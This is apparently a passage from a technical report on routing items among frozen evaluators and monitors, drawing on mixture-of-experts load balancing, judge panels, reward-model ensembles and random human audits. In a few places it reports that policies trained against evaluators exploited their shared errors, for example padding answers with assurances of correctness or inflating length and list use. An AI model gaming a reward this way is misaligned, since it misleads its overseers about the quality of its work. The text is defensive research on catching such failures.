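Developers of mixture-of-experts networks usually prevent collapse with a load-balancing loss, a training penalty that pushes the router towards using its experts equally. It was designed to keep neglected experts from staying untrained, and it does that well. Frozen evaluators don't have that problem, and using them equally doesn't ensure that a rare failure reaches the evaluator able to catch it.

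### How the standard loss works

Most networks use some version of

loss = α N (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where N is the number of experts, f_i is expert i's share of the tokens in a batch, P_i is the average probability that the router gives expert i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four experts have shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, and the average probabilities match the shares. Leaving out α, the loss is 4 × (0.97² + 3 × 0.01²), or 3.76. With equal shares it is 1.

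The shares are counts, and a tiny change in the router's scores usually leaves them as they were. The gradient therefore runs only through the probabilities, and the shares determine how much each bit of probability costs. For a token with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the gradient for expert j's score is proportional to

p_j × (f_j − (p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + p_N f_N))

If every token has the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum in the inner brackets is 0.941. The gradient is +0.028 for the favourite's score and −0.009 for each of the others. Training moves scores against the gradient, so the favourite's score falls and the other three rise.

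The formula also implies that this push weakens as the router becomes more certain. It is three times as strong when the favourite has 50 per cent of the probability as when it has 97 per cent, and 28 times as strong at 97 per cent as at 99.9 per cent. The loss should therefore be better at preventing collapse than at reversing it. Once all shares are equal, the push is zero for every token, and the loss no longer affects which tokens go where.

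### Evidence that balancing works inside networks

Shazeer and colleagues used an earlier form of this penalty in 2017. They added up the weights the gate gave each expert over a batch, called each total the expert's importance, and penalised the squared coefficient of variation of these totals, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. For shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, this is 2.76. If the average probabilities match the shares, the standard loss is exactly one more than this value, so the two measure the same thing.

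A second penalty covered load, the number of examples each expert received, because one expert might get a few examples with large weights and another many with small weights. A count has no useful gradient, so the gate added random noise to its scores, and the penalty used the probability that each expert would be selected if the noise were drawn again.

Shazeer and colleagues tested different strengths of the two penalties in a language model with 256 experts, four of them active at a time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

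| Weight of importance penalty | Weight of load penalty | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 1.07 |

Without a load-balancing penalty, the busiest expert processed about 28 per cent of the examples. The reported variation in load implies that the model effectively used about 25 of its 256 experts, and it predicted text about as well as a balanced model with only 32 experts, which had a perplexity of 39.7. Any penalty restored the benefit of the other experts, and changing its strength a hundredfold made almost no difference.

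Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Slicing and Dicing* from more than 2,000 training runs. Balancing settings mattered little within a reasonable range, but the weakest setting performed worst at every model size.

### Balancing with a bias instead of a loss

A strong balancing loss has a cost, because its gradients interfere with those of the network's actual task. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, removed the loss and gave each expert a bias b_i. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when it selects experts, but ignores it when it weights their outputs. After each batch, the training program updates the bias:

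b_i ← b_i + u × sign(average load − load of expert i)

With u at 0.001, each batch lowers every overloaded expert's bias by 0.001 and raises every underloaded expert's by the same amount. If an overloaded expert typically scores 0.1 more than an underloaded one, the gap closes after about 50 batches.

In a network with 3 billion parameters, the busiest expert's load was 52 per cent above average with the standard loss and 4 per cent above with the bias method. The bias method also improved perplexity slightly, from 7.97 to 7.92.

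Developers of large models have since adopted the method, usually with a small balancing loss alongside it. According to Li, DeepSeek-V3 keeps a very weak one to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same combination, with bias steps that shrink during training so that unusual batches don't disturb a router that has settled.

The fixed step causes trouble in networks with very many experts. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ID Balancing*, point out that the correction is the same size whether an expert is slightly or massively overloaded. In their network with 768 experts, three of them active per token, the busiest expert's load under the fixed step peaked at 212 times the average in one layer, or about 83 per cent of all tokens. The worst peak with the standard loss was 72 times the average. The language model Kimi K3 avoids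 fixed steps by using the scores in the current batch to calculate the bias that would give each expert roughly its equal share. Jin and colleagues instead make each correction proportional to the error and add a further correction if the error is growing. This cut the worst overload to less than half that of the best competing method.

The bias method doesn't always produce the better model. Li, Rothermel and colleagues found no clear winner with up to 128 experts. With more experts, the bias method hurt performance, perhaps because its steps of 0.001 were too coarse. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) trained a network with 10.3 billion parameters using each method. It averaged 66.25 per cent on seven tasks with the standard loss and 64.31 per cent with the bias method.

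### How the loss changes the router

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, examined what the standard loss does to the router. The router scores expert i by the product of a learned vector, r_i, and the token's internal representation, x. Ordinary training changes r_i only on tokens that go to expert i, and always along the direction of x, so r_i builds up a record of the tokens its expert has processed. The expert's input weights change along the same directions, which means the router and the expert develop together.

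The balancing loss disrupts this process because P_i depends on the scores of all experts, so every token moves every router vector along the token's representation x, including the vectors of experts that never process the token. Since these representations don't average out to zero, the router vectors can all accumulate the same component.

To measure the effect, Ahrac and colleagues trained two billion-parameter networks from the same starting point, one with the standard loss and one with the bias method. They compared the router vectors of different experts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

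| Layer | With the standard loss | With the bias method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Middle | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Last | 0.57 | 0.13 |

On average, the loss made the vectors nearly three times more similar. Ahrac and colleagues argue that this leaves the router with less information for telling experts apart.

However, a component that all the vectors share raises every expert's score on a token by the same amount, so it doesn't change which expert is chosen. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* proves, for a simplified balancing loss, that training tends to make such shared directions irrelevant to the choice. Some of the similarity may therefore be harmless. The network with the standard loss also had a second penalty on the size of the scores, which acts on all router vectors too. The study shows a large change in the router's geometry, but the harm from it appears to be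 small, since the two networks predicted web text almost equally well, with perplexities of 20.54 and 20.40.

In a result that bears more directly on rare failures, Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned vectors with running averages of the tokens each expert had received and kept the bias method. This router had the best balance, with the busiest expert only 3.7 per cent above average, but its predictions were somewhat worse. Its prediction loss was 0.061 higher than the learned router's on the rarest tenth of target tokens and no higher on the most frequent ones. They explain that an average represents typical tokens well and unusual ones poorly. Someone checking only the balance would have missed this problem, although the balance didn't cause it.

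### Balanced networks can still route badly

A balancing loss also doesn't measure whether another expert would have handled a particular token better. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in trained networks. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, uses eight of 128 experts per token. For each token in a correct solution to a mathematics problem, they compared the router's choice in the last layer with 32 other sets of eight experts by measuring how much probability the model gave to the correct next token with each set.

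On about 79 per cent of tokens, nearly every set of experts worked well. On the hardest 7 per cent, the router chose the best of 33 sets only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a random pick. The best alternative raised the correct token's probability from 40 to 61 per cent on average. That gain partly reflects choosing in hindsight, since the best of 33 options will usually look good, but the router clearly failed to choose the better sets where the choice mattered most.

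Pressure towards equal use can also make experts redundant. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) reports experiments on data generated from a known mixture of components, which made it possible to check what the network had recovered. When the network was free to use its experts unequally, the effective number of experts was almost exactly right. With a strong push towards equal use, training succeeded less often, even when the true components were equally common. The balanced networks also needed nearly all of their experts to predict accurately, whereas the unbalanced ones needed only about as many as there were components.

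Teng and colleagues tried to make experts more competent as well as equally used. Their method estimates how much of the prediction loss each expert is responsible for, based on its weight in the output and the size of its contribution. Experts with higher estimates get more weight in training, and the method keeps the balancing loss. In the network with 10.3 billion parameters, this raised the average score on seven tasks from 66.25 to 67.67 per cent. A smaller network improved from 54.03 to 55.23 per cent with the balancing loss and to 54.48 per cent without it.

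They also forced a smaller network to use middle-ranked experts instead of the router's top choices. The prediction loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25 under standard training and from 3.18 to 7.07 under the new method. The increase was 4.3 per cent smaller under the new method, but sending tokens to the wrong experts was still very harmful. Specialisation didn't suffer, and the statistical dependence between a text's subject and the choice of expert rose by 12.9 per cent.

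The method is less suited to rare specialists than its aim suggests. It divides each expert's total estimated loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch, so an expert that receives few tokens gets a low figure even if it handles all of them badly. The update rule also changes the weights very little. At the best setting for the larger network, a difference of 1 between two experts' estimated losses changes their relative weight by only about 1 per cent, so some of the benefit may come from another part of the method. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on rare subjects.

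### Equal totals and coverage

All this evidence concerns experts inside networks, so applying it to evaluators is an inference. A balancing loss, like the effective number of evaluators, depends only on how much traffic each evaluator gets, whereas coverage depends on which items each one gets. Suppose a pool of four frozen evaluators receives 10,000 items a day, 100 of which contain a failure that only evaluator D can catch.

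| What the router does | Balancing loss, without α | Coverage of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sends everything to A | 4.00 | 0% |
| Picks at random with equal chances | 1.00 | 25% |
| Divides items into four equal groups by an irrelevant feature | 1.00 | about 25% |
| Sends the 100 items to D and the rest to A | 3.92 | 100% |
| Sends the 100 items to B and the rest to A | 3.92 | 0% |

Balancing improves on complete collapse, since choosing evaluators at random catches a quarter of the failures D could catch. But the load-balancing loss is almost as high for the router with perfect coverage as for the collapsed one, and it is the same for the router that sends the failures to the wrong specialist as for the one with perfect coverage.

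Equal use and full coverage are compatible in principle. The router could send D the 100 items and 2,400 others, which would add no mistakes if D were as good as A on those others. But if A is right on 90 per cent of ordinary items and the rest of the pool on 80 per cent, equal use produces about 740 extra mistakes a day. With random choice, it also catches 25 failures, or one for about every 30 extra mistakes. This may be worthwhile if the failure is dangerous, but a developer who knew which items to send to D could avoid nearly all of the extra mistakes.

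The bias method first moves the items with the smallest gap between the router's scores for the favourite and the neglected evaluator, so its effect on coverage depends on whether the rare items are among them. In the earlier shrinkage case with five labelled examples, the router scored the specialist 3.3 points below the favourite on the rare slice and 5 points below elsewhere. A rising bias would therefore move the rare slice first, and coverage would be complete while the loads were still far from equal.

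Load balancing can fail to send a specialist the items it is needed for if the feedback comes from training loss, which can make the specialist look worst where only it is right. Suppose a router chooses between two evaluators, and the specialist scores between 0.05 and 0.15 below the favourite on ordinary items, evenly spread, but 0.20 below on a rare slice where only it can catch the failures. The bias in the specialist's favour settles near 0.10, which gives it half of all items but none of the rare slice, whereas random choice would give it half of that slice too.

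Frozen evaluators also keep their abilities without balancing, and a minimum selection probability can keep the router's estimates of them up to date without equal use. Balancing in networks also prevents overloaded processors from delaying the rest. Li notes that the experts on one device don't need equal loads as long as the devices have similar totals. A company with limited capacity for each of its monitors might have a similar reason to spread the load, but doing so would help with speed and cost rather than with catching failures.

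### A balancing term in a reward model

The argument for balancing is much stronger if the evaluators learn together with the router, as the four experts in the robotics reward model PrefMoE do. Its penalty on unequal use is

penalty = 0.01 × [(ḡ₁ − ¼)² + (ḡ₂ − ¼)² + (ḡ₃ − ¼)² + (ḡ₄ − ¼)²]

where ḡ₁ is the average weight that the gate gives the first expert over a batch, and so on.

Yuan and colleagues report that without this penalty, the gate collapsed onto a single expert within 1,000 passes through the data, a tenth of the full training run. This is direct evidence that a balancing term can prevent collapse in an evaluator whose parts learn together. But they mention the collapse in only one sentence and give no figures for the weights or the collapsed model's accuracy.

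The full model did better than a single-expert version on most tasks. On six simulated walking and running tasks, robots trained with its rewards averaged 84.3, against 77.4 for the single-expert version. On opening a door, they succeeded 74.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.8 per cent for the single-expert version. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people agreed about what a good attempt at the door looked like, so the gate gave all four experts nearly equal weight and the model gained nothing from having them. The penalty can't prevent this because it is zero whenever the average weights are equal, whether the gate picks a different expert for each kind of movement or blends all four equally every time.

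### Rewarding dependence between item and choice

Some recent networks use an objective that does distinguish between these two cases. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) maximises the mutual information between token and expert:

mutual information = H(average choice) − average H(choice for one token)

The first term is the entropy of the overall shares, which is high if the network uses all its experts. The second is the average entropy of the router's probabilities on individual tokens, which is low if the router makes definite choices. In the example with four evaluators, the mutual information is zero for both the collapsed router and a router that chooses at random.

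*Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* combines similar incentives by keeping the standard loss and adding a term that rewards definite choices of expert for each token. It adds this term because experts with equal loads can still end up doing the same thing. A 7-billion-parameter network trained this way on 58 billion tokens had 5.6 per cent lower perplexity and 40 per cent better balance than OLMoE, a comparable open model.

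*DuoMI* (2026) applies mutual information to networks that run the same layers twice. Each expert's total load can be the same in both passes even if every token changes experts, so the method measures the fraction of each token's experts that change between passes and keeps the average within set limits.

These objectives solve only part of the problem for frozen evaluators. The router that divides items by an irrelevant feature has a mutual information of 1.39, the highest possible with four evaluators, but only about 25 per cent coverage. The router with perfect coverage has a mutual information of only 0.056, as does the one that sends the failures to B. An arbitrary division can be useful inside a network, where each expert learns to handle the tokens it receives, but a division among frozen evaluators has to match the abilities they already have.

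An objective that improves coverage therefore needs to include how well each evaluator does on each item. Yoon and colleagues did something close to this with experts. They froze the experts and retrained only the router in the last layer, using comparisons between its choices and the alternatives. This changed less than 0.001 per cent of the network's parameters and improved results on competition mathematics. To do the same with evaluators, a developer would have to run several of them on the same items and find out which were right.

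## Ways to keep several evaluators in use, and their cost

Every way of keeping several evaluators in use requires extra calls or labels from people, or causes extra mistakes on ordinary items. The table compares four designs for a pool of seven evaluators with one clear favourite.

| Design | Calls per item | What it guarantees | What the developer must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every evaluator on every item | 7 | Every failure reaches every evaluator | How to combine conflicting verdicts |
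| At least 2% of each slice for each evaluator | 1 | Each evaluator receives at least 2% of every kind of failure, on average | The slices, unless the share is random |
| The favourite everywhere, plus one specialist on slices that make up 10% of items | 1.10 | The specialist sees every failure in its slices | The slices, and the right specialist for each |
| All seven on a random 2% of items, one call otherwise | 1.12 | A fair comparison of all seven, given trusted labels for the sample | Nothing about the slices |

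The last cost is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 7 = 1.12. A minimum share must apply within each slice, because a router could otherwise meet an overall minimum by sending an evaluator only ordinary items. Exp3's minimum probability avoids this even if the slices are unknown, because it spreads the share at random.

A minimum share and random full-panel checks both give each of the six other evaluators 200 of every 10,000 items. Under the minimum share, the six decide 1,200 items without the favourite, which adds about 120 mistakes if they are 10 percentage points less accurate than the favourite on ordinary items. Panel checks require 1,200 extra calls but add no mistakes, because the favourite's verdict is still available for every item. They also need fewer trusted labels. One label grades all seven verdicts on a panel item, so 200 labels give 200 results for each evaluator. Getting 200 results for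 each of the six others under the minimum share would take 1,200 labels.

Neither design catches many rare failures directly, because a specialist still reviews only about 2 per cent of them. The designs help later, if the developer uses the results to change the routing.

The minimum share per slice is mostly untested for evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues ran Exp3 on reward models, but they measured average accuracy, not coverage. There is much more evidence for full panels and for specialists assigned to fixed slices.

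### What another judge adds to a panel

Zhu and colleagues start from a labelled set of items on which every candidate judge has already run. For any panel of judges, they group the items by the pattern of verdicts and predict the average label for each pattern. The panel's risk is the average squared difference between prediction and label. The value of one more judge, j, given a panel S, is

gain = risk of S − risk of S with j added

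Suppose judge A labels half of all responses harmful, and that 80 per cent of those are harmful, compared with 20 per cent of the responses it labels safe. The prediction is 0.8 or 0.2, and the risk is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. An exact copy of A has a gain of zero because it never splits either group. Judge B is no more accurate than A but agrees with it only three quarters of the time. Among the responses A labels harmful, 90 per cent are harmful when B agrees and 50 per cent when B disagrees. If, among the responses A labels safe, 10 per cent are harmful when B agrees and 50 per cent when B disagrees, adding B lowers the risk to 0.75 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.13, so B's gain is 0.03.

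A judge's role depends on its gain, which is how much it adds to the panel. A copy's gain is below a set threshold, both overall and on every slice, so the policy never calls it. A complement's gain over all items is above the threshold, so the policy calls it every time. A specialist's gain is large enough on some slice, and the policy calls it only there. A judge can be both a complement and a specialist, and a complement can become a copy once a similar judge joins the panel.

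The program that builds the panel starts with no judges. It repeatedly adds the judge with the largest gain on held-out examples and stops when no gain exceeds the threshold, normally 0.005. It then repeats the search within each slice, keeping the judges already chosen.

This threshold would exclude any judge that helps only on a rare kind of failure, unless the developer has declared that kind of failure as a slice. Squared error can't exceed 1, so a judge that changes the prediction on one item in 1,000 has an overall gain of at most 0.001. Its gain within the right slice could be large, but the policy can use the judge this way only if something identifies the slice before the judge is called. Human labels would come too late for this on JailbreakBench, so Zhu and colleagues divided the responses into two slices using a GPT-4 classifier's verdict, which is included in the dataset.

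| Policy on JailbreakBench | Risk | Accuracy (%) | Judge calls per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best judge | 0.1183 | 83.5 | 1 |
| Selected panel without specialists | 0.1199 | 82.6 | 1.90 |
| Selected panel with specialists | 0.1094 | 85.3 | 2.29 |
| All seven, average label for each pattern | 0.1291 | 84.1 | 7 |
| All seven, trained combination | 0.1069 | 84.5 | 7 |

The policy with specialists performed nearly as well as the best full panel with a third of the calls. But the evidence is weak. Each test set had only 149 responses, so the accuracy lead over the single best judge amounts to fewer than three responses, and the 95 per cent intervals for the two risks overlap. The figure of 2.29 also leaves out the GPT-4 call, which would bring the total to 3.29 if it were counted the same as a judge call. No specialist was assigned to the same slice in five or more of the ten random splits.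 Zhu and colleagues therefore advise using only the judge that kept recurring here, and collecting more labels before adding specialists.

A full panel needs more labelled examples as well as more judge calls. Calling all seven judges gave either the lowest or the highest risk in the results table, depending on how the verdicts were combined. Seven yes-or-no verdicts can form 128 patterns, and there were at most 149 labelled examples, so a lookup table with an average for each pattern must have based many of those averages on one or two examples. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), a companion study, compared such lookup tables with simpler ways of combining verdicts in 20 settings. The simpler methods had lower error in 16, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. In artificial data where the label depended on six verdicts jointly, the lookup table's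 error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover the patterns.

The evidence for specialists is stronger on LLMBar, where they helped raise accuracy from the best single judge's 68.2 per cent to 73.3. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test twice, each time replacing one of the judges with a different model. In all three versions, the policy had a lower risk than a panel chosen without regard to slices, although it made about one more call per item. However, the policy routed comparisons using LLMBar's labels, which mark each one as natural or as one of four adversarial kinds. A deployed system would not have these labels and would need a classifier to guess them. The labelled set also has to resemble later traffic. A plan built mostly on natural comparisons did not work well on a mostly adversarial batch, although a plan built on adversarial comparisons worked well on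 natural ones.

On two other datasets, Arena100K (human preferences between chatbot answers) and SummEval (graded summaries), the method kept a single judge for all items. On SummEval, the single judge had a risk of 0.0450, compared with 0.0601 for the pattern table over all seven judges and 0.0446 for the best trained combination. Six extra calls per item therefore reduced the risk by 0.0004 at best. This kind of concentration is justified, at least on average, because the other judges were tested on labelled items and didn't prove useful.

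The extra calls are sometimes worth their cost. On RewardBench, a trained combination of all seven judges had a risk of 0.0201, about a third lower than the 0.0291 of the selected panel, which used 1.80 calls. On a set of programming tasks, by contrast, an evaluator that runs unit tests reduced the risk to zero, and the method then called no language model.

### Routing for data that may change

Zhang and colleagues designed a router, RACER, to handle the mismatch between labelled data and later traffic. It chooses between the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of one judge model. An ordinary router of this kind maximises accuracy on its training pairs while keeping the average cost within a budget. RACER considers reweightings of those pairs within a set KL divergence of the original data. It maximises accuracy under the least favourable reweighting and keeps the average cost within budget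 under the most expensive one.

In practice, the weight of training pair i is proportional to

exp((r̄ − rᵢ)/τ)

where rᵢ is 1 if the chosen mode judged the pair correctly and 0 if not, r̄ is the average, and τ controls the strength of the effect. With τ at 1, a wrongly judged pair counts 2.72 times as much as a correctly judged one. If 20 per cent of pairs are wrong, they make up 40 per cent of the total weight.

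Zhang and colleagues trained routers on one kind of data and tested them on another. Reweighting for accuracy gave the best results when the new items needed less computation than the old ones. When the new items needed more, reweighting for computation kept the router within its budget but made it somewhat less accurate. They also tested RACER on three public benchmarks, with a budget of four times the computation used by the non-reasoning mode. Its accuracy was 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than that of the best of three earlier routing methods, depending on the size of the judge.

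The budget also limits how many items the router can send to the reasoning mode, but it doesn't stop the router from sending every item to the non-reasoning mode. If an item uses four units of budget with reasoning and one without, and the budget averages two units per item, the reasoning mode can handle at most a third of the items. RACER includes a term that rewards varied choices during training. At the tightest budget, removing this term lowered accuracy from 85.5 to 85.2 per cent, and making it ten times as strong as the lowest setting lowered accuracy to 84.8 per cent.

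This kind of robustness offers limited protection against rare failures. With τ at 1, a slice that makes up 0.1 per cent of the training pairs gets at most about 0.27 per cent of the weight. A smaller τ would raise that limit, but it would also raise the weight of mislabelled pairs. A failure absent from the training data has no weight to increase. The experiments also don't show how the method would handle several independent evaluators, because both options are modes of the same model.

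### Reward-model ensembles and the errors they share

Calling every evaluator is the oldest of the four designs. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used it against the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured a year earlier. They kept Gao's setup, in which a large "gold" model replaces human judgment. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a variance penalty.

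Suppose four of the models give a response a score of 2 and the fifth wrongly gives it 7. The mean is 3, the minimum is 2, and the mean minus half the variance is 1. A response that all five models score at 2.5 would lose to the first response under the mean but beat it under the other two rules. The minimum also best protects a specialist model's influence, because one model's low score is enough to give a response a low overall score.

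Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate disagreement among people, then had the reward models pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Quality eventually fell when the models' scores were averaged, but not under the other two rules, which gave a final gold score up to about 75 per cent higher than a single reward model did. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty on changes to the language model prevented it altogether. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

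Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using preference labels from people. Ensembles helped, and helped more when their members had separate pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. On summaries, responses chosen by separately pretrained ensembles beat the starting model's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for single reward models.

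But the members also shared errors, which the language model learned to exploit during training. About 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the language model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and included less numerical detail when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members had all learned similar associations and extended them in the same wrong way to text unlike their training data.

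Later work made ensembles need less computation but did not remove this objection. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three reward models with one network that has three output heads, and this also reduced overoptimisation. But if members differ because they were pretrained separately, heads on one network should have even more errors in common.

Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. Among Kohli's nine judges, the three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors each consisted of models from different companies. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if they had been independent. On two other datasets, the majority vote was right 77.7 and 88.7 per cent of the time, while the best single judge was right 84.2 and 91.2 per cent of the time. Identifying the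 best judge requires labelled data, but so does weighting the nine judges well.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that a panel's scores alone can't reveal such errors, because a real difference in quality would produce the same scores as a shared error. Suppose each of five judges' scores contains a shared error with variance V and an individual error with variance 1. The error of the average score then has variance V + 1/5, while the expected disagreement among the judges is 4/5 whatever V is. If V rises from 0 to 3, the variance of the average score's error rises from 0.2 to 3.2, but the expected disagreement stays the same.

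In one small test of five judges, a language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was right for 44 of the problems. Selecting by the average score of all five judges gave a right answer for 12 problems, while selecting by the best single judge's score gave a right answer for nine. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than the average.

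Routing has compared well with ensembles in the two experiments on reward-model routers. Averaging four reward models gave the lowest accuracy in LASeR's reasoning tests, and Wu and Lu report that BayesianRouter outperformed ensembles while calling one model per pair. These results concern average quality, however, and neither a router nor an ensemble can avoid errors that all its evaluators share.

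### Trusted labels on a random sample

A few trusted labels can prevent a drop in accuracy that additional evaluators don't prevent. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on GSM8K and rewarded it when an evaluator judged its solution correct. After long training, accuracy dropped sharply even as the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with assurances that the answer must be right. Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy dropped in the same way. When they returned to one evaluator and showed it the true answer on 10 per cent of the prompts, accuracy remained stable. With 1 per cent, it declined only slightly.

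Those labels entered the reward directly, so the experiment doesn't test random checks as a way to correct a router. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) is closer to that use. Its method combines judges' verdicts with human labels on a random 5 to 15 per cent of items to estimate an average human rating. In one test, all the judges failed together on about 8 per cent of items, and the method's error limits still held. The limits are valid because the method chooses the items for human labelling at random. Better judges only reduce the number of labels needed. "Anytime-valid" means the limits hold however often someone looks at the results, which suits a system under continuous monitoring.

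Running full panels on 2 per cent of 10,000 items would give 200 labels, which would measure the favourite's accuracy with a standard error of about 2 points if it is right 90 per cent of the time. Rare slices are harder to measure, because one that makes up 1 per cent of traffic would contribute only two items to the sample. If the developer can recognise the slice, raising its sampling rate to 20 per cent yields 20 items and increases the average only from 1.12 to 1.13 calls per item. Overall averages must then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Only the uniform sample helps with slices that nobody has thought of, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 items would appear in that sample about once every 50,000 items of traffic.

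Each part of this design has some support, but the full design is still only a proposal for evaluator routers. Its closest tests are the tax audits and customs checks, in which people did the inspections.

### What to log

To detect collapse, an operator needs the shares for each slice and a tally of which evaluators caught which confirmed failures in the random sample. The router should make its normal choice on a sampled item before the full panel runs, so that the record shows what would have happened without the check. The table gives an invented example.

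| Slice | Favourite's share (%) | Confirmed failures in the sample | Caught by the favourite | Caught only by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 97 | 40 | 36 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 97 | 20 | 9 | 8 |
| Medical advice | 97 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The identical shares suggest that the router has collapsed. This does little harm on general questions. In mathematics, other evaluators caught eight failures that the favourite missed, so there is a specialist for the router to find. The medical sample is too small to show much. None of its three failures was caught only by another evaluator, but the true proportion of such failures could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 30 failures and still no such catches, the limit would be about 10 per cent.

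No evaluator caught the remaining three failures in mathematics or general questions, so better routing wouldn't have helped with them. Similarly, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that when models answer questions, the items they all get wrong limit how well any method of choosing among the models can do. On open-ended tasks, correlations between pairs of models understated the number of such items by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Counting these items directly is therefore safer than inferring their number from how often two evaluators fail together.

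Disagreement between the favourite and the other evaluators is also worth logging for each slice, because it requires no labels. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9 per cent of the items on which all nine judges agreed and on 63.1 per cent of the rest, so disagreement points to likely errors. If disagreement rises in one slice, that is a good reason to label more items there. Because judges share many errors, low disagreement does not show that the favourite is right. High disagreement may only mean that the other evaluators are poor.

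Published advice on alarm levels comes from work outside routing. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends tracking how often people override a clinical LLM judge, holding a formal review if the rate exceeds 15 per cent, and watching for drift in the judge's scores. It also found that studies with human checks used a median of three people, too few for stable estimates of reliability. The override rate is also a poor sign of collapse if people review only what the favoured evaluator flags.
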